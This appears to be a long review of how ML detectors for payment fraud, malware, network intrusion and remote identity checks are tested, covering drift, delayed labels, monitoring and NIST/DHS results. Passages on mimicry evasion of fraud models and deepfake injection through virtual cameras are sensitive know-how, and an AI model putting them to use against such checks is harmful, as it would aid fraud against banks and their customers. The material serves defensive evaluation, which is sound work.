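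| Apps tested | F1 | Malware missed | Honest apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14, months kept back | 97% | 2% | 2.7% |
| 2016–17 | 59% | 51% | 1.9% |
| 2018–25 | 47% | 64% | 1.3% |

The detector missed more and more malware while its false alarms fell, a clear case of silent degradation. The experiment doesn't show how much of the degradation came from new attack methods, because legitimate apps also changed over those years.

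Nobody would leave a detector without retraining for 11 years, so these figures are close to a worst case. On an older dataset, the share of malware that the same kind of detector missed rose from 22% to 45% within about five years. The decline can be mild over shorter periods. For example, *AsmRAG* (2026) reports that the F1 of EMBER, an established detector, fell from 0.948 to 0.905 over about 18 months.

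Newer designs may lose accuracy more slowly. In *Moirae* (2026), a detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 dropped from 92% accuracy on 2017 apps to 62% on those from 2021. The paper's own system, a group of AI agents that observe what an app does when it runs, stayed between 87% and 92% without training on the older apps. Its recall still fell to about 77% in 2021, partly because some apps didn't show their hostile behaviour during the test. The comparison may also overstate the system's advantage, since a general-purpose model built after 2021 could already contain knowledge of those attacks.

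Chow and colleagues found that even when researchers follow TESSERACT's rules, the result depends heavily on which years they choose. One detector had an average F1 of 0.42 when trained on apps from 2015 and tested on apps from 2016, but 0.83 when trained on apps from 2017 and tested on apps from 2018. The app store mattered even more. DREBIN, a well-known detector, scored 0.78 when the training and test apps all came from Google Play, but 0.27 when the test apps came from other stores.

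*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, by Arp and colleagues, had already warned against taking malware from one source and harmless apps from another. Chow and colleagues show that a detector trained on such a mixture scored 0.90, but only 0.08 when they swapped the sources, because it had learned to recognise which store an app came from instead of whether it was malware.

### Network attacks kept out of training

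Intrusion detectors often classify flows, each of which summarises the size and timing of the packets in one connection. A single attack campaign can produce thousands of nearly identical flows. If researchers shuffle the flows before splitting them into training and test sets, the detector trains on near copies of the attacks in the test set.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) measured how much detectors' scores depend on how the training and test data are separated. The main dataset, CIC-IDS2017, contains 2.8 million flows from normal traffic and staged attacks. When the flows were split randomly between training and testing, the best detectors reached an F1 of 0.997. Campos then held back whole campaigns for testing, or whole days where the data didn't identify campaigns. The best F1 fell to 0.596, and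 that detector missed 53% of attack flows, even though nobody had altered the attacks to evade it.

Much of the drop came from faulty data. The same test gave an F1 of 0.949 and a recall of 91% on a version of the dataset with corrected flows and labels. Campos kept only the successful attacks in that version, which may have made the task easier.

Even a detector that scored 0.949 would perform poorly on a real network. About a quarter of the flows in the corrected data are attacks, so the reported precision of 98.9% implies that the detector wrongly flagged roughly 0.3% of harmless flows. At that rate, only about one alert in 180 would be real in Axelsson's imagined office, where two events in 100,000 are hostile.

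Campos also trained detectors on the 2017 data and tested them on CIC-IDS2018, which comes from a different network but contains attacks made with largely the same tools. A random forest detected 68% of the attack flows and a boosted-tree model only 24%. When the models were trained on the 2018 data and tested on the 2017 data, the forest detected 40% and the boosted-tree model 30%. The forest's 68% is about the same as the best recall when Campos held back campaigns within the 2018 data, so a new network was no harder for the forest than a new campaign.

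Other researchers have found larger drops. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest was 95% accurate on one dataset and 99.8% accurate on another, but less than 40% accurate when trained on either and tested on the other. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites a study of industrial devices in which F1 fell by up to 30 percentage points between datasets.

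### Do real attackers work this way?

White-box attacks assume knowledge that few criminals have. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues examined 100 evasive phishing pages and the entries to a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. They could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to attack a real system, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that outsiders can't see inside network detectors or freely test inputs on them, so the most practical attack is to vary the traffic blindly.

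This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a successful evasion raises no alert. Even if a bank later finds the fraud, it can't tell from a €40 purchase whether a person or an optimising program chose the amount.

Attackers may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that they could try random changes and keep whichever works best. FRAUD-RLA learned only from acceptances and refusals. Mimicry takes even less effort. With 1,000 genuine payments to copy, it got 85% of frauds past the forest when the attacker could set every feature. When the attacker could not change the histories, it got 26% past, eight percentage points more than the share of ordinary frauds the forest missed. Low-effort variation therefore works well against a detector that relies on features the attacker controls, and much less well otherwise.

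People who run fraud systems describe opponents who adapt. *FraudFox*, a paper from Amazon (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026), reports that fraudsters change their behaviour in response to the company's past decisions. *SR-Fraud*, from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026), reports that attackers adapt before the labels arrive and that short bursts of attacks can cause losses before the model is retrained. In both accounts, attackers can adapt without doing any mathematics. However, both accounts come from people presenting a remedy, and neither reports how often such attacks succeed.

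A laboratory success rate therefore measures how often an attack would get through if the attacker had the knowledge, control and time assumed in the experiment, not the share of real attacks that succeed. For a bank worried about ordinary thieves, the mimicry results and the tests on later or withheld attacks are the better guide. White-box results are more useful for finding weak points, provided the attack changes only fields that a criminal could change.

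### What the defences gained and cost

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers add altered attacks, correctly labelled, to the training data. Zeng and colleagues compared it with an ensemble, which averages the scores of three different models, and with input clipping, which pulls extreme values back towards the normal range. The table gives PR-AUC under attack. On the first three datasets, the attacks were limited to fields that an attacker could realistically change.

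| Data | No defence | Adversarial training | Input clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| Loans | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Card payments with scrambled features | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training helped most where the attack had done the most damage. The ensemble performed best only on the scrambled card data, where results varied widely between runs, and it did far worse than the undefended network on the other two payment datasets. Averaging several models evidently does not protect against an attacker who can mislead enough of them.

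The comparison covers only attacked records, so it doesn't measure how the defences affect accuracy on ordinary payments. Lunghi and colleagues (2023) warn that making a model more robust generally lowers its accuracy on ordinary data, and that training against one kind of attack often fails to protect against others. Such training also takes computing time. To train against CaFA, developers would have to run the attack on every batch of training data, which Ben-Tov and colleagues say could make the defence impractical.

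A small loss of accuracy can cancel the benefit of adversarial training. Suppose the training raised the invented bank's false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.6% and left its recall for ordinary fraud at 90%. On a calm day, alerts would rise from 5,895 to 6,894, more than the 6,500 its reviewers can handle. The reviewers would catch about 849 ordinary frauds instead of 900, so the training would have to stop at least 51 evasive frauds a day to make up for the frauds missed.

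Specialised detectors have the same problem. When Campos trained a separate model for each type of network attack, recall for one kind of flood attack in the 2018 data rose from 0.2% to 68%, but only half of that model's alerts were correct. Given the mix of traffic in the dataset, it must have wrongly flagged roughly a quarter of all other flows, though some of those were attacks of another type.

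## Experiments with changed behaviour and late feedback

A detector can perform worse when honest customers change their habits, even if attackers change nothing. Suppose the invented bank's model wrongly flags 0.125% of honest domestic payments and 2% of honest foreign ones. When 20% of payments are foreign, the overall false positive rate is 0.5%, as before. If customers travel more and the foreign share reaches 40%, the overall rate rises to 0.875%, although the rate for each kind of payment is unchanged. Alerts increase from 5,895 to about 9,640 a day. Reviewers can still check only 6,500 a day, so the share of fraud they catch falls from 90% to 61%.

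The bank would notice the extra alerts on the first day and might raise the threshold to reduce them. But if thieves had also started buying abroad, the higher threshold would let more of their payments through, and the bank might not find out for weeks because labels arrive late.

Some services pay out before they can know whether a transaction is good. *ChequeMark* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes business customers who deposit cheques after hours. The bank makes the money available on the next business day, but a domestic cheque can take five business days to clear and a foreign one up to thirty days.

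### Honest traffic that resembles an attack

When customers travel abroad more often, the bank sees more of a behaviour that its model was already trained on. A new kind of honest behaviour causes a different problem if it resembles an attack. For example, an AI agent that shops for its owner may load pages faster than a person, connect from a data centre instead of a home, and buy at any hour, much like the programs that criminals use to test stolen cards.

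Suppose a shop receives 1,000 automated orders a day, 950 of them hostile, and its bot filter blocks every automated order. The filter is right 95% of the time. If customers then start using agents to place 1,000 more orders a day, all of them honest, the filter is right less than half the time, even though the hostile programs haven't changed. This is concept drift, because an automated order is now much weaker evidence of an attack.

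Retraining the filter would help only if the shop had labelled examples of honest agents and a feature that distinguished them from hostile ones. Blocked orders rarely provide such examples. Letting all automated orders through would also admit the 950 hostile ones.

### Watching the inputs and the scores

Until labels arrive, an operator can compare recent inputs with older ones. Financial firms commonly use the population stability index (PSI). The operator sorts past payments into groups, such as domestic and foreign, works out each group's share of the total, and does the same for recent payments. The index adds up one term per group:

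PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If the shares move from 80/20 to 60/40, the domestic term is −0.2 × ln(0.75), or 0.0575, and the foreign term is 0.2 × ln(2), or 0.1386. They add up to 0.196, just under the usual alarm level of 0.2. The change that reduced the invented bank's catch by a third would therefore not have set off the alarm. A foreign share of 41% would have, with a PSI of 0.215. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) points out that the 0.2 threshold is standard practice but has no established error rates. The index measures how far the shares have moved, whether or not the model depends on them.

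Another monitor estimates the model's accuracy from its own scores, a method called confidence-based performance estimation. It requires calibrated scores, meaning that about 20% of the payments with a score of 20% are fraud. The software adds up the scores to estimate the number of frauds. On a calm day, the invented bank's 5,895 alerts would have an average score of about 15%, which implies 900 frauds, and the scores of all other payments would add up to 100, which implies 100 missed frauds. The estimated recall is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%, which is correct.

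Suppose fraudsters adopt the new method that cuts recall to 60%. The model raises 5,595 alerts and misses 400 frauds, which get low scores because they resemble honest payments in the training data. If the average scores of flagged and unflagged payments stay the same, the software estimates that there are 854 frauds among the alerts and 100 among the rest, so it still puts recall at about 90%.

The estimate depends on calibration, which concept drift spoils. Solozobov calls this circular because the method becomes unreliable, and typically overestimates performance, under the very change the operator needs to detect.

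*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) uses a related method that replaces the estimates as labels arrive. A pending payment with a score of 20% counts as one-fifth of a fraud until the bank learns whether it was fraudulent. The bias of the interim figures depends on how badly calibrated the scores are. In tests on artificial data and four real datasets, the method recovered the true recall in some real settings but only partly corrected precision and F1.

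Operators can also estimate the total number of victims from the first complaints. If 30% of victims normally report the fraud within a day, 60 reports on the first day imply 200 victims. But if a new scam takes longer to notice and only 15% of victims report it within a day, the true number is 400. Comparing the model with a second one does not depend on how quickly victims report fraud, but it fails if the change in behaviour misleads both models in the same way.

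### Drift that input monitors cannot detect

PSI and confidence-based estimates use only the inputs and the model's scores. If concept drift leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, the distribution of an unchanged model's scores stays the same too, so these monitors can't detect the drift. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, a paper from American Express, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) accept this limit and look only for drift that changes the distribution of inputs.

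The practical limit is even tighter for fraud, which is so rare that fraudsters can completely change their behaviour without visibly moving a bank's overall figures. Suppose all 1,000 of the invented bank's daily frauds were domestic and the fraudsters moved every one of them abroad. The foreign share of payments would rise from 20% to 20.1%, and the PSI would be about 0.000006, more than 30,000 times below the alarm level.

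Solozobov tested three kinds of label-free monitor on IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of 590,540 online payments from about six months. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first 30 days and altered the next five 30-day periods in three ways. The monitors tracked the model's inputs, scores and uncertainty. A change counted as detected if their combined score was more than 0.05 lower than in the same period without the alteration.

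| What changed | How Solozobov simulated it | Periods in which the monitors detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | Increasing random noise in three features | 5 of 5 |
| Inputs and labels | Random noise in features, and 3% to 30% of labels flipped | 5 of 5 |
| Labels only | A growing share of frauds relabelled as honest | 0 of 5 |

By the last period of the third test, the relabelling had cut the recorded fraud rate to 0.2%. The combined score was 0.294, the same as it would have been without the change, while the score of a version that used the true labels had fallen to 0.008.

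The zero follows from the design, since the monitors had no access to anything that changed. The two perfect results are less impressive because they relied on comparison with an unaltered copy of the same month, which an operator would not have. The model was also weak, with an F1 of only 0.133, and erasing frauds from the records is an odd way to simulate a new kind of fraud. The experiment confirms the reasoning behind the blind spot but provides little evidence of how often real drift would go undetected because of it.

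Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, repeated the approach on 1.37 million loans from 11 years. Changing only the labels again had no effect on any of the monitors. In later periods, natural changes in the loan data alone pushed the combined warning score to its maximum, so it could not distinguish ordinary change from injected damage.

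### Drift without a loss of performance

False alarms about a model that still works are also common enough to matter. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, trained a random forest on the first 60% of the IEEE-CIS payments and tested it on four later periods of 59,054 payments each. Between 54% and 70% of the 376 features showed statistically significant shifts, yet the model's ability to rank frauds above honest payments did not fall significantly in any period.

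Ozechi also trained a model to predict whether a payment came from the training period or a later one. If the relation between inputs and fraud had changed, including fraud labels in its training data should have improved its predictions, but they did not improve significantly. Both tests found covariate drift but no detectable concept drift.

The large share of shifted features partly reflects the size of the dataset. With this many payments, a gap of about 0.6 percentage points between the old and new distributions is enough to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but may not affect the model. Solozobov cites a similar result from deployed supply-chain models, where every drift test was highly significant but none of the shifts mattered in practice.

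The bank in the opening example could still be at risk despite Ozechi's result, because the test measured ranking, which doesn't depend on where the threshold lies. A model can rank payments as well as before while more payments from honest customers score above the threshold, leaving reviewers with more cases than they can check. The result also doesn't apply to every model. In the same study, the F1 of a detector that looked for unusual payments without using labels fell from 0.27 to 0.20, though the later payments also contained less fraud, which may explain part of the drop.

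Xu and colleagues at Royal Bank of Canada tested a change in the customer mix more directly. They built a test set in which 20.7% of business customers had held their accounts for less than 18 months, compared with 5.6% in an ordinary sample, and kept the number of frauds at 88 among 3,418 customers. They compared XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, with a combination of three models that also looked for unusual customers and suspicious networks of transactions.

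On the ordinary sample, the combination and XGBoost each caught 83 of the 88 frauds. With more new customers, the combination caught 80 and XGBoost 79. This is a difference of one fraud, though the paper presents it as evidence that the combination copes better with change. The data were also all artificial, and Xu and colleagues warn that tree models can learn the rules that generated the data.

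This test also could not have produced the flood of alerts that the invented bank faced, because each system flagged a fixed 3% of customers, or 103 people. False alarms could rise only by displacing frauds from the list, and they rose from 20 to 23 for the combination and from 20 to 24 for XGBoost. With a fixed quota, a surge in suspicious-looking customers doesn't lengthen the reviewers' queue, but it can push frauds off the list.

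Labels don't prevent every false alarm either. If the number of frauds at the invented bank halved while recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, precision would fall from 15% to 8%. An operator who tracked only precision might retrain the model unnecessarily. Prati and de Faria instead tracked recall and the share of honest events the model correctly let through. Their detector raised no extra false alarms when only the mix of fraudulent and honest events changed, but detectors based on the overall error rate did.

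### Changed customers or broken data?

Before responding to an alarm, an operator needs to know whether customers' behaviour has changed or the software is recording it incorrectly. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may drop because people have lost interest, which may call for retraining the model, or because a failed link between two tables has filled in zeros for active listeners, which may call for a repair.

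Existing methods estimate a model's current performance by assuming one cause or the other. Leest and colleagues simulated each cause and measured how far the estimated F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) was from its true value.

| What really changed | Error if the method assumes no change | Error if it assumes changed customers | Error if it assumes faulty records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
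| Records of their behaviour | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right. When both causes were present, an operator would have done better to assume that the model's performance hadn't changed.

Leest and colleagues' own method starts with older data whose labels are known. It uses logs from the data pipeline to reproduce current faults in the older data, for example by deleting the same share of ages as is missing now. It then gives more weight to customers in the older data who resemble current ones, runs the model on this data, and compares the predictions with the known labels. Repeating the test without one of the faults shows how much repairing that fault would help.

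On the subscriber data, the method's average F1 error was about 7 to 8 percentage points, depending on the fault, compared with 11 for assuming no change. On loan data with missing fields, its error was 3.4 points, slightly worse than the 2.9 for assuming no change. Conditions were favourable in both tests, because the researchers introduced the faults themselves and gave the method information about all of them. They did not test it on fraud.

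A 12-week simulation at the streaming service, with labels arriving after 37 days, showed the method's usefulness and its main weakness. In week 6, user profiles failed to load for a large share of subscribers, but repairing this would hardly have improved the model. Fixing how the system recorded payment types would have helped most. In week 8, the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled from the previous week, and the model's performance dropped sharply. The method missed this drop, which also occurred without the simulated faults. Nothing the method could reproduce from the old data explained it.

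### Retrain, alert or roll back

Corrupted data are a strong reason not to retrain at every alarm. Suppose a faulty update makes a bank's software record amounts in cents instead of euros, so that the €180 headphones appear as 18,000. If the bank retrains its model on a month of such records, the model learns to treat 18,000 as an ordinary amount. Once an engineer repairs the fault, recorded amounts are a hundred times smaller than in the training data, and a suspicious purchase of €5,000 no longer looks large. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* that adapting to corruption is an error because it changes the recorded inputs but not the relation the model should learn.

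The researchers designed rules for choosing between three responses. The system retrains only if a drift detector has raised an alarm, at least 70% of the labels for the new training data have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by at least 5 percentage points. If there are signs of trouble but not all these conditions are met, it alerts a person and keeps the current model.

A retrained model first handles a fifth of the traffic and then all of it, with the old model kept in reserve (a canary release). The system rolls back if the new model performs clearly worse than the old one, if it does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the incoming data look corrupted.

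Sadeghian and colleagues compared these rules with simpler policies on 13 real data streams, five of them with added changes. None of the streams were about fraud. Labels arrived 800 cases late, and a normal retraining used 2,700 cases, roughly like a bank that waits a month for labels and trains on three months of payments. The table gives average results for three streams. Each figure is the number of correct predictions minus a penalty for the responses, where one retraining counts as much as one wrong prediction.

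| Policy | Flights, original data | Flights, subtle corruption that lasts | Electricity, brief corruption and then real drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 289,503 | 291,741 | 24,956 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 324,869 | 324,879 | 31,687 |
| Retrain at every alarm | 330,968 | 327,337 | 31,093 |
| Retrain at every alarm, with a canary release | 321,438 | 319,573 | 28,087 |
| Full rules | 302,233 | 301,518 | 31,300 |

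At this setting, one of the two policies that retrained freely had the best score on every stream, though on one it only tied. The researchers had expected their rules to match or beat every simpler policy. Even with corrupted flight records, retraining at every alarm scored about 35,600 points more than never retraining.

This result doesn't show that retraining on corrupted data is safe. Retraining helps on the flight data even when they are clean, so its benefit may have outweighed the damage from the corruption. The corruption also lasted until the end of the data, so no retrained model had to work with repaired records, as the bank's model would once the error with cents was fixed. In the electricity test, where the corruption ended, the full rules did 207 points better than retraining at every alarm but 387 points worse than scheduled retraining.

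Much of the full rules' disadvantage came from caution. Because the system could retrain once 70% of the labels had arrived, it often fitted new models to fewer cases than competing policies did. The canary release then delayed good models and rejected some of them. Removing the canary release, which also removed the ability to roll back, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. Caution did prevent unnecessary retraining. On one stream with a sudden change, the full rules retrained twice on average before the change, compared with 17 times for the policy that retrained at every alarm.

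If retraining stays off for too long after a rollback, the system can't respond to real drift that follows the corruption. Sadeghian and colleagues tested this on an additional stream with 500 clean cases between the corruption and the drift. With a fixed pause of 5,000 cases, retraining was still locked when the drift arrived in all 30 runs. The full rules, which lift the lock once the data have been clean for 200 cases, had unlocked retraining by then in every run and reached an accuracy of 67%, against 62% for the fixed pause. The researchers chose the timing to produce this situation, so the result shows that a fixed pause can fail but not how often it would.

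The best policy depends heavily on what retraining costs. If testing and approving a new model cost a bank €5,000 and an average wrong decision cost €50, one retraining would cost as much as 100 errors. At that ratio, the full rules clearly beat all three main alternatives (never retraining, retraining on a schedule and retraining at every alarm) on only one of the 13 streams. On three others, they did so only once a retraining cost as much as about 150 to 240 errors. On all four streams, the advantage disappeared at still higher retraining costs, where never retraining was better.

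A bank would also have to weigh missed frauds and blocked honest customers separately. The experiments treated all wrong predictions as equally bad, so a new model that blocked 100 fewer honest customers but missed 50 more frauds would count as an improvement.

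## Tests of face recognition and remote identity checks

In most of the experiments so far, researchers tested systems they had built or trained themselves. NIST and the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) run independent test programmes for face checks. They put many vendors' systems through the same trials, so no vendor can choose a test that favours its own product.

In a remote identity check, the customer usually photographs an identity document and takes a selfie. Software then checks that the document is genuine, compares the selfie with the photo on the document, and looks for signs that the camera is seeing a live person instead of a picture or a mask. Engineers call the last check liveness detection or presentation-attack detection.

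### Two errors in matching faces

One-to-one matching compares two photos and gives a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system treats the photos as showing the same person. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that the software wrongly rejects, as when a bank turns away an honest customer. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that it wrongly accepts, as when a bank lets a thief into a customer's account.

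As with payments, moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, so a vendor could make either error rate look good. NIST prevents this by setting each algorithm's threshold to give the same false match rate, one in 100,000 in the tests below, and then comparing false non-match rates.

### When everyone put on a mask

Within weeks of the pandemic's start, many honest users were wearing masks. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) measured how masks affected 89 algorithms that developers had submitted to NIST before the pandemic. It used software to draw masks on photos of travellers at the US border and compared these with unmasked photos from the same people's immigration applications. In November, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) repeated the test on 65 algorithms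 that NIST had received since mid-March.

| False non-matches | Before the pandemic | Since mid-March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Best algorithms, no mask | 0.3% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Best algorithms, mask | About 5% | 2.4% to 5% |
| Algorithms that were good without masks but coped badly with them | 20% to 50% | 10% to 40% |
| Median increase, nose uncovered | 10 times | 6 times |
| Median increase, nose covered as usual | 25 times | 20 times |
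| Median increase, mask close to the eyes | 36 times | 30 times |

At a border gate with 10,000 travellers a day, officers would have to check 30 people manually at a rate of 0.3%, 500 at 5% and 5,000 at 50%. The algorithms in the third row all had error rates below 1% on unmasked faces, so accuracy on unmasked faces was a poor guide to which algorithms would work well on masked ones.

Accuracy on masked faces partly recovered. Some developers cut their error rates to a tenth of what they had been, but the median fell by only about a quarter. NIST judged the best results with masks to be about as good as the best without masks in mid-2017. It didn't know which developers had designed their software for masks. The tests covered software that developers had sent to NIST, so an airport would benefit only after installing a new version.

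NIST drew the masks digitally, which let it run the test on 6.2 million photos, but real masks fit less neatly and may interfere with a camera's exposure or focus. Error rates at an actual gate could therefore have been higher.

When only the new photo showed a mask, false matches usually became slightly rarer, so the change hurt convenience more than security. When both photos showed masks, as they might if an airport photographed passengers at check-in and again at the gate, many algorithms rejected fewer honest people, but most accepted impostors 10 to 100 times as often at the same threshold. A false match rate of one in 100,000 would rise to between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Staff would see shorter queues but no sign that security had worsened. Two algorithms, from the developers Idemia and Pensees, kept nearly the same false match rate whichever photos showed masks.

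NIST advises operators to test their algorithm on their own images. Some have little choice, because NIST may never have tested their software. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) examined five products, two of which used face-matching algorithms that NIST had not yet tested.

### Fake faces in front of the camera

Even a perfect face matcher would accept a good photo of the account holder. In a presentation attack, someone holds a printed photo or a screen up to the camera, or wears a mask. The attacker may want to pass as another person or to avoid being recognised, for example by a casino that checks faces against a list of banned players.

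In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine images. All the algorithms were passive, meaning they judged an existing image or video without asking the user to do anything. The table shows the best result for each kind of impersonation attack at two settings. NIST kept three of the attacks secret to discourage developers from tuning their software to them.

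| Attack | Attacks missed if the system rejects 1% of honest users | Honest users rejected if the system misses 1% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or screen | 0% | 0.01% |
| The same, with its edges out of view | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Secret attack, type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Secret attack, type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Secret attack, type 4 | 13% | 20% |

NIST suggests the first setting for border gates, where such fraud is rare and queues matter, and the second for bank accounts, where a successful impostor is costly. A bank that wanted to stop 99% of type 4 attacks would have had to turn away one in five honest customers, even with the best algorithm for that attack. Attackers who used the same method to hide their own identity succeeded even more often. At the border-gate setting, the best algorithm missed 62% of them.

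These figures come from different algorithms, because the best one differed from row to row. Ngan and colleagues report that few of the 82 algorithms detected attacks well. Adding up the scores of four of the more accurate ones gave better results than the best single algorithm on every kind of impersonation. By contrast, a combination of models did badly under attack in Zeng and colleagues' payment tests. The two results may not conflict, because NIST's attackers had prepared their photos and masks beforehand and did not adapt them to the combination.

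### How many honest users get turned away

DHS also tested the other parts of the identity check. It kept the vendors anonymous in its 2024 demonstration. The figures here come from the trade publication Biometric Update.

Nine of 16 systems matched people to their identity documents more than 99% of the time, while the worst matched nobody, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Impostors demographically similar to their victims succeeded ten times as often as random impostors. In the 2025 round, the ratio for the median system was about 11, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. A thief who can choose among many stolen documents will probably pick one with a similar face, so a false match rate measured on random pairs understates the danger.

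DHS tested 15 passive liveness detection systems and six active ones, which ask the user to do something such as blink or turn their head. It asked vendors to aim to reject 1% of honest users and set a limit of 3%. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that all six active systems exceeded the limit, rejecting between 3.5% and 58.6% of honest users. The error rate was 20% for people aged 46 and over and 9% for younger adults.

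The passive systems had much better results than the active ones, but the two groups were tested differently. Volunteers used the active systems live, while the passive systems received images that staff had helped to take in good light. Nine of the 15 passive systems met the limit and the median one rejected nobody, though the worst rejected 38%.

Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, while another system missed 88% of attacks with screens and printouts. The median miss rate for those simple attacks was 2%. DHS withholds vendors' names and mainly the successful companies identify themselves, so a bank can't look up whether its own supplier came last.

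The 2025 liveness test covered six active and 12 passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports these results:

| Type | Systems | Met the limit on rejecting honest users | Met the limit on missing attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Passive | 12 | 8 | 1 |

Most passive systems were therefore set up in a way that rejected few honest users but let too many attackers through. The only passive system that met both limits missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest users. One active system stopped every attack but rejected slightly more than the permitted 5% of honest users.

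These counts can't show whether the technology improved after 2024, because DHS changed the limits. One active system passed in 2025 even though it rejected 4.8% of honest users and missed 3.3% of attacks. Both rates exceeded the previous year's 3% limits. As with fraud alerts, most of the people it rejected would be honest if attackers were rare.

Document checks did worst. None of the seven systems in the 2025 test was robust, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One met the target for stopping fakes, and another met the target for accepting genuine documents. Only the document check can stop a fraudster who puts their own photo on a forged licence, because even an excellent face check will pass a live person whose face matches the document.

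Each part also wrongly rejects some honest customers. Suppose a document check rejected 10% of them, a face matcher 1% and a liveness check 5%. If the errors were independent, about 15% of honest customers would fail at least one of the three.

### Poor light and nobody to help

*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026), which has a DHS co-author, tested how nine commercial passive systems treated honest users in conditions a customer might face when opening an account at home, such as poor lighting and no help from staff. Companies or agencies were already using eight of the nine. In September 2024, 634 volunteers took selfies on three models of smartphone. The last column covers selfies they took with only an app's instructions to guide them.

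| Honest users rejected | Office light, staff help | Very low light, staff help | Office light, no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems below 3% on every phone | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Average | 4% | 14% | 8% |
| Median | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Worst system on its worst phone | 44% | 66% | 39% |

One system rejected practically nobody in office light on any phone. In low light it rejected 66% of users with an iPhone 14, 38% with a Google Pixel 7 and only 4% with a Samsung Galaxy S22. A bank that had tested it only in office light, or only on the Samsung, would have had little warning of these rejections.

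In low light, eight of the nine systems failed more than 3% of the time, but only four failed more than 10% of the time, so whether they fail "often" depends on the threshold. Howard and colleagues estimate that low light roughly quadruples the odds of a false rejection and unassisted capture doubles them. The estimate for unassisted capture is less clear because the lamps in that test also had a warmer colour and a different angle.

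One system stayed at or below 2% throughout. That alone doesn't make it the best choice, because the study didn't measure missed attacks, and a system that accepted everyone would have had a perfect score.

### Deepfakes that bypass the camera

In an injection attack, the attacker feeds a digital image or video straight into the software that normally receives the camera's signal, instead of holding something up to the camera. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes two ways of doing this with a virtual camera, a program that imitates a physical one. The attacker can play a video prepared in advance, or film their own face while a deepfake program replaces it with the victim's in real time. The second method may be better suited to an active check, because the fake face can turn or blink when the attacker does.

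In NIST's tests with printed photos and screens, error rates rose for every algorithm when the edges of the photo or screen and the attacker's hands were out of view. This suggests that injected video, which shows neither, could be harder to spot.

NIST left injection attacks out of its 2023 evaluation, and the DHS liveness figures above also cover only presentation attacks. A system that stopped every mask and printout in those tests may still accept an injected deepfake. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which an animated face made from a single photo passed representative commercial liveness checks. The experiment shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed against current products.

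Standards bodies have begun to specify how to test defences against injection attacks. A European technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, sets out test methods, including tests with honest users. Another European specification, which covers identity checks for trust services such as electronic signatures, requires independent testing by those methods. International work started later. *Biometric Standards Update* (Grother, 2025) reports that a joint working group on injection attacks began in 2025.

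Researchers are also looking for evidence outside the picture. *Virtual camera detection* proposes a way to recognise the software that injects the video. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* uses a phone's motion sensors, which can record how the user moves the phone while taking a selfie. The paper tests 15 methods of analysing these signals, but it uses controlled stand-ins for attacks and states that this falls short of a full evaluation under the European specification. Neither paper is an independent test of products that banks use.

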